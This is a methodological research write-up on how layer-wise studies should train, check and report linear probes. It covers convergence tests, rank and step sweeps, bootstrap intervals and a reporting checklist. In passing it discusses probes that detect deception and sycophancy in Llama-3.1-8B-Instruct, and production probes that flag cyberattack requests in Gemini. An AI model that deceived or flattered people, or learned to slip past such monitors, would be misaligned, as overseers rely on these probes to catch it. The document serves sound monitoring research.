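Bajwa and Poesio used the difference of means to choose a layer for detecting each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored all 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training data and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for whether a situation is high-stakes. They suggest that more complex behaviours need deeper layers. However, the deception probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so layers 19 and 20 were almost as good for deception as layer 12. Breaking ties by taking the earliest layer also favoured a low number.

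They then trained logistic-regression probes at the same layers, which they acknowledge gives the difference of means a mild advantage. They also had to choose how to combine the tokens of a text. For sycophancy, they selected layer 19 by averaging over the tokens of each reply, but at that layer a difference-of-means probe on the last token alone did better, with an AUROC of 0.976 against 0.928. A sweep with the last token might have picked a different layer.

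## What should a layer-wise study report about its probes?

A layer-wise study should report enough for readers to tell whether a low score comes from the layer or from the probe. It should include both the probe's settings and how well the probe fit at each layer, because the same settings can fit one layer well and another badly.

### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
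| Input scaling, and whether it uses each layer's own statistics | Scaling affects how fast a probe learns, how strongly a penalty restricts it and which directions PCA keeps. |
| Optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size | Together with the number of steps, these determine how far the weights can move. |
| Stopping rule, patience and the smallest improvement that counts | Slow progress or noise can trigger a patience rule before the probe has finished learning. |
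| The step at which each layer's probe stopped | Some layers may have run into the step limit while others levelled off first. |
| Rank, or PCA size with the variance kept at each layer | The same number of components can keep most of the variance at one layer and less than half at another. |
| Penalty at each layer, with its formula | In some software a larger number means a weaker penalty. |
| Search grid, trials per layer and choices at the edge of the grid | More trials raise the best validation score, and a choice at the edge suggests that a better value may lie outside. |
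| Data used to choose settings and layers | Choosing on the test data inflates the reported score. |
| Seeds, and what each one changes | A seed that changes nothing important makes a result look more stable than it is. |
| Training and test scores at every layer | A low training score suggests a poor fit, while a large gap between the two suggests overfitting. |

A layer-wise study that uses converged linear probes should draw a new set of training examples for each seed. When Johny and Sankoorikal refitted a logistic regression to the same frozen features, every seed gave the same result because neither the data nor the fitting procedure had changed. In a preliminary check on five models with three sampling seeds, Acharya and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.042 in individual results.

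A study should report how it chose a probe's directions as well as the probe's rank. At the final layer of their models, Acharya and colleagues kept the directions that each model uses to distinguish the possible answers. With three examples in the prompt, probe accuracy was 0.12 higher with these directions than with the same number of random directions, but only 0.017 higher than with the same number of principal components.

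A study should also report how its examples were labelled. Jia and Mu first labelled most of their examples with a keyword rule, and their probes reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. When they relabelled the examples with a language model, the same kind of probe on the same features reached 75.0 per cent. They attribute the difference to the keyword rule, whose labels partly depended on how they had inserted each error.

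### Is the fit unfinished or the layer hard?

A curve of score against training steps can distinguish a slow layer from a hard one. Suppose both have an R² of 0.35 after 100 steps. The slow layer is the one from the early-stopping example, whose most important feature has low variance. At the hard layer, even the best linear probe explains only 35 per cent of the target.

| Steps | R², slow layer | R², hard layer |
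|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

At step 100, the slow layer's R² is rising by only about 0.001 per step, so its curve looks nearly flat over a short stretch. Doubling the number of steps makes the rise visible. Researchers should plot R² against steps on a logarithmic scale and compare results at step counts that differ by at least a factor of two.

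A simpler warning sign that training stopped too early is a best validation score in the last epoch, which can be seen in the training logs. This happened in 58 of 90 fits in Johny and Sankoorikal's 10-epoch runs on raw features from the EEG model BIOT. If the scores had levelled off and differed only by noise, it would have happened in about 9.

Training and test scores together help narrow down the cause:

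| Training score | Test score | Effect of more steps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Both rise | Training stopped too soon |
| Low | Low | Neither changes | The probe has reached its limit, or its steps have become too small |
| High | Low | Test score stays low or falls | Overfitting |
| High | High | Little change | Adequate fit |

A curve of score against rank shows whether a rank limit is lowering a layer's score. If the test score is still rising at the highest rank tried, more directions would probably help. If it levels off at a low value, extra directions don't help. Plotting all the layers' curves together also shows any rank at which one layer overtakes another.

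Rank curves can also reveal unfinished training. If training loss rises with rank when there is no penalty, the optimiser has stopped too soon or got stuck. If training loss improves but the test score falls, the extra directions are mostly fitting noise.

A low score that does not improve with more training steps and a higher probe rank is good evidence that a linear probe cannot easily extract the property at that layer, provided the fits have converged and there is enough training data. A nonlinear probe might still extract it.

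### How to test for convergence

At the minimum of a smooth training loss, the gradient is zero, so a small gradient suggests that training is nearly finished. For their logistic regressions, Johny and Sankoorikal minimised

(1/n) Σ loss + ‖w‖²/(2Cn)

where n is the number of training examples and C is the inverse of the penalty strength. They counted a fit as converged if it stopped before 20,000 iterations, gave no warning and had every component of the gradient below 0.00001.

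They specify that this threshold applies to the average loss. Software that minimises the summed loss finds the same weights, but its gradient is multiplied by the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a fit that passes with a gradient of 0.000005 on the average loss would have a gradient of 0.05 on the summed loss and fail.

The penalty makes it possible to calculate how much further the loss could fall. It gives the objective a curvature of at least 1/(Cn) in every penalised direction, so if g is the gradient, the remaining improvement is at most

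Cn‖g‖²/2

Ignoring the unpenalised constant, with 256 features, 10,000 examples and every component of the gradient g below 0.00001, the training objective is at most 0.00013 above its minimum at C = 1 and at most 0.013 above it at C = 100, so the same gradient threshold guarantees less when the penalty is weak. Johny and Sankoorikal also checked directly by refitting all 120 selected probes with a tolerance of 0.000000001. Validation AUROC changed by less than 0.1 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) in every case.

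The study fitted each of its 120 probes with seven penalties, and all 840 fits converged. For 45 of the probes, the selected penalty was at an edge of the grid, 39 at the strongest and 6 at the weakest. Convergence means that a fit found the best weights for its penalty, but when the selected penalty is at an edge, a better one may lie outside the grid. Johny and Sankoorikal report both counts and say that they did not widen the grid.

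Their separate search with AdamW had more selected fits at an edge of the search range, 864 of 1,010, including 428 at the highest learning rate. Some of these may not matter, because the lowest weight decay was zero and could go no lower.

The gradient test works best for an ordinary linear probe, whose loss has no false minima. A probe with factored weights, A = LR, has a zero gradient when L and R are both zero, even though it has learned nothing. For such probes, researchers can train from several starting points and, at the highest useful rank, compare the result with a converged logistic regression that has the same penalty.

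### What matched probes changed in the EEG study

Johny and Sankoorikal checked a claim that extra training improved BIOT by 36.2 AUROC points and a second model, CBraMod, by 29.5. Much of the apparent gain arose because the released code, by default, started the extra training from random weights but compared the result with a pretrained model. For CBraMod, the way the probe read the model's features also affected the apparent gain.

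Matched probe training reduced several of the remaining gains. Two recipes with more extra training had gained 21.1 and 21.5 points with a 10-epoch probe, but gained 2.4 and 3.1 points when probe tuning was the same for every version of the model. None of the eight comparisons using converged logistic regressions showed an improvement. Five supported a difference of less than 3 points in either direction. The other three were inconclusive, with one interval extending to a gain of 10.8 points.

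Although the study compares adaptation methods and not layers, its results for frozen features show how much the fit can affect a comparison between two sets of activations. These are AUROCs on two test patients:

| Probe | Pretrained BIOT | Random BIOT | Lead for random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs, raw features | 55.0 | 90.1 | 35.1 |
| 10 epochs, standardised features | 79.1 | 88.4 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression | 84.0 | 89.1 | 5.1 |

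The pretrained features gained 29 points from a better fit, while the random ones lost 1. Two layers whose feature sizes differ as much could produce the same kind of false gap.

### What recent studies disclose

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They list the optimiser (AdamW), learning rate (0.0001), weight decay (0.003), batch size and number of steps, but not input scaling. They used a single layer halfway through the model because they wanted a good detector rather than a layer profile.

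| Study | Layers probed | End of training | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | 1 | 1,000 full-batch steps | 100 seeds |
| Bajwa and Poesio, attention probe | 1 per behaviour, chosen from 32 | 200 full-batch steps, no early stopping | 3 seeds |
| Acharya and colleagues | 12 per model | At most 200 solver iterations | 3 cross-validation folds |
| Johny and Sankoorikal, logistic regression | Encoder output only | Gradient below 0.00001 | 5 seeds, or 3 seeds for each of 5 patient splits |

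These studies are examples and don't show how common such reporting is. Bajwa and Poesio list "none" for early stopping on their attention probe, so readers don't have to guess. For their logistic regressions, they give a penalty of 10 and a limit of 1,000 iterations. Readers could tell whether the limit mattered if the paper also gave the number of fits that reached it.

Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough limit on how far AdamW can move a weight. The limit is about 1 (200 × 0.005) for Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe but only about 0.1 (1,000 × 0.0001) for Kramár and colleagues' probes, even though they were trained for five times as many steps.

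Kramár and colleagues may not have fully trained one of their probes. On public datasets with Gemma-2 9B, they report a median AUROC of 0.81 for their linear probe, compared with 0.94 for an earlier study's logistic regression (0.95 in one of their tables). They attribute the shortfall, which varied greatly between tasks, to settings tuned for much larger probes. The linear probe did slightly better than logistic regression on technology news, 0.97 against 0.96, but scored 0.67 against 0.99 on virtue ethics. The two methods may also have differed in other ways, such as how they combined tokens, so a plot of score against training steps would help show whether the probe was undertrained.

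Kramár and colleagues disclosed this problem and used the stronger logistic regression as their baseline. A researcher who used only the linear probe in a layer-wise study might have concluded that the model barely represents virtue ethics.

They also report how much choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data lowered the test loss. In their main experiment, the test loss of a linear probe fell from 0.064 for the median seed to 0.062 for the selected one. For one attention-based probe, it fell from 0.076 to 0.045. A study that keeps the best seed at each layer should therefore report the median as well.

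### A minimum check for 32 layers

Suppose a study predicts 45 part-of-speech tags from a 32-layer model. It could test three training budgets (1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 steps), three ranks (5, 15 and 44) and five seeds:

32 layers × 3 budgets × 3 ranks × 5 seeds = 1,440 fits

Rank 44 is the useful maximum for 45 classes. For a yes-or-no property, the study could vary the number of PCA components instead.

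The check would take two hours at five seconds per fit. With a constant learning rate, it needs only 480 runs, because each 16,000-step run can save the probe when it reaches each of the two shorter budgets. If the learning-rate decay depended on the length of the run, each budget would require a separate run.

The study can then average the scores over seeds and report the peak layer for each setting. In this invented example, the peak moves to earlier layers as training continues:

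| Steps | Rank 5 | Rank 15 | Rank 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| 4,000 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| 16,000 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

When results are averaged over seeds, the peak layer ranges from 17 to 22 across settings. Most of that spread comes from the shortest runs, and after 16,000 steps the peak is at layer 17 or 18 for every rank. The study should also report the range across the 45 combinations of setting and seed, since averaging can hide peaks that move from seed to seed.

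### An interval for the gap between two layers

The probes at two layers usually make many of the same mistakes, so a study should compare them word by word. Suppose that on 1,000 test words, each from a different sentence, the probe at layer 18 gets 920 right and the probe at layer 24 gets 900 right, a gap of 2.0 percentage points. Only the layer 18 probe is right on 50 of the words, and only the layer 24 probe is right on 30.

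To compute a bootstrap interval, a study draws 1,000 words at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the accuracy gap between the layers. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the gaps as the interval. Here the interval would run from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give about −0.5 to 4.5, which wrongly suggests that the layers might be equal. If sentences contribute several words each, the study should draw whole sentences, because errors within a sentence tend to be correlated.

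To use all five seeds, the researcher can average each word's result over the seeds before resampling. Resampling the seeds would be less reliable, since Johny and Sankoorikal note that bootstrap intervals from only five units tend to be too narrow. The researcher should also choose the two layers using other data, because picking the highest and lowest layers on the test set would exaggerate the gap.

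Intervals from cross-validation need a further adjustment because the training sets overlap. A correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio published in 2003 makes a standard interval 1.5 times as wide for ordinary five-fold cross-validation. In the EEG study, one gain of 1.7 points had an interval of 0.1 to 3.3 before this correction and −1.0 to 4.4 after it.

### A test for the setting-by-layer interaction

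To compare two layers, a study can test just the change in the gap between them. Suppose layer 18 trails layer 24 by an average of 0.3 points after 1,000 steps and leads by 2.0 after 16,000. If the changes for the five seeds are 2.4, 1.9, 2.7, 2.1 and 2.4 points, the average is 2.3, with a 95 per cent t-interval of 1.9 to 2.7. The longer training clearly changed the comparison for these test words.

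To test the whole profile, the study can calculate the change in score at every layer for each seed, then subtract that seed's average change:

d(ℓ) = S(ℓ, 16,000 steps) − S(ℓ, 1,000 steps) − average change over layers

If longer training helps every layer equally, d(ℓ) contains only noise. The test statistic is T = Σ d̄(ℓ)², where d̄(ℓ) is the average over seeds. The researcher recalculates T for every combination of seeds, each time reversing the sign of d at all layers for the seeds in that combination. The p-value is the share of combinations for which T is at least as large as the original. Reversing all of a seed's layers together preserves the correlation between them.

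Five seeds are too few for this test. They allow only 32 combinations of reversals, and reversing all five gives the same T as reversing none, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06. Johny and Sankoorikal describe the same limit for their five patient splits. Six seeds would lower the minimum p-value to about 0.03 and raise the total to 1,728 fits.

A high p-value doesn't show that the profile is stable, so the study should also report the largest change in the gap between any two layers. A table of scores at every setting made this kind of comparison possible for the penalty sweep on tabular models.

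### Methods text and a matching claim

A methods section for the invented study might read as follows:

> We standardised the activations at each of 32 layers using each feature's training mean and standard deviation. We trained linear probes of rank 5, 15 and 44 with Adam, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256 words. We used no early stopping and saved each probe after 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 steps. We used validation sentences to choose each layer's penalty from the same seven values, and 4 of the 32 choices were the smallest or largest value. We drew new training sentences and starting weights for each of five seeds, which gave 480 runs and 1,440 saved probes. At rank 44 and 16,000 steps, accuracy at every layer was within 0.2 points of that of a logistic regression trained with the same penalty until every component of its gradient was below 0.00001. We used a pilot study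 on separate sentences to choose layers 18 and 24 for comparison. The supplement gives training and test accuracy for every probe.

"The model stores parts of speech at layer 18" would go well beyond this evidence. A better claim would be:

> After 16,000 steps at rank 44, linear probes predicted part of speech 2.0 points more accurately from layer 18 than from layer 24 (95 per cent bootstrap interval 0.5 to 3.5). After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 0.3 points higher at layer 24. The most accurate layer was between 17 and 22 in all nine settings, and was 17 or 18 in the longest runs. We conclude that a well-trained linear probe can extract part of speech more easily from layer 18 than from layer 24 of this model. These results do not show which layer contains more information about part of speech or where the model uses that information.
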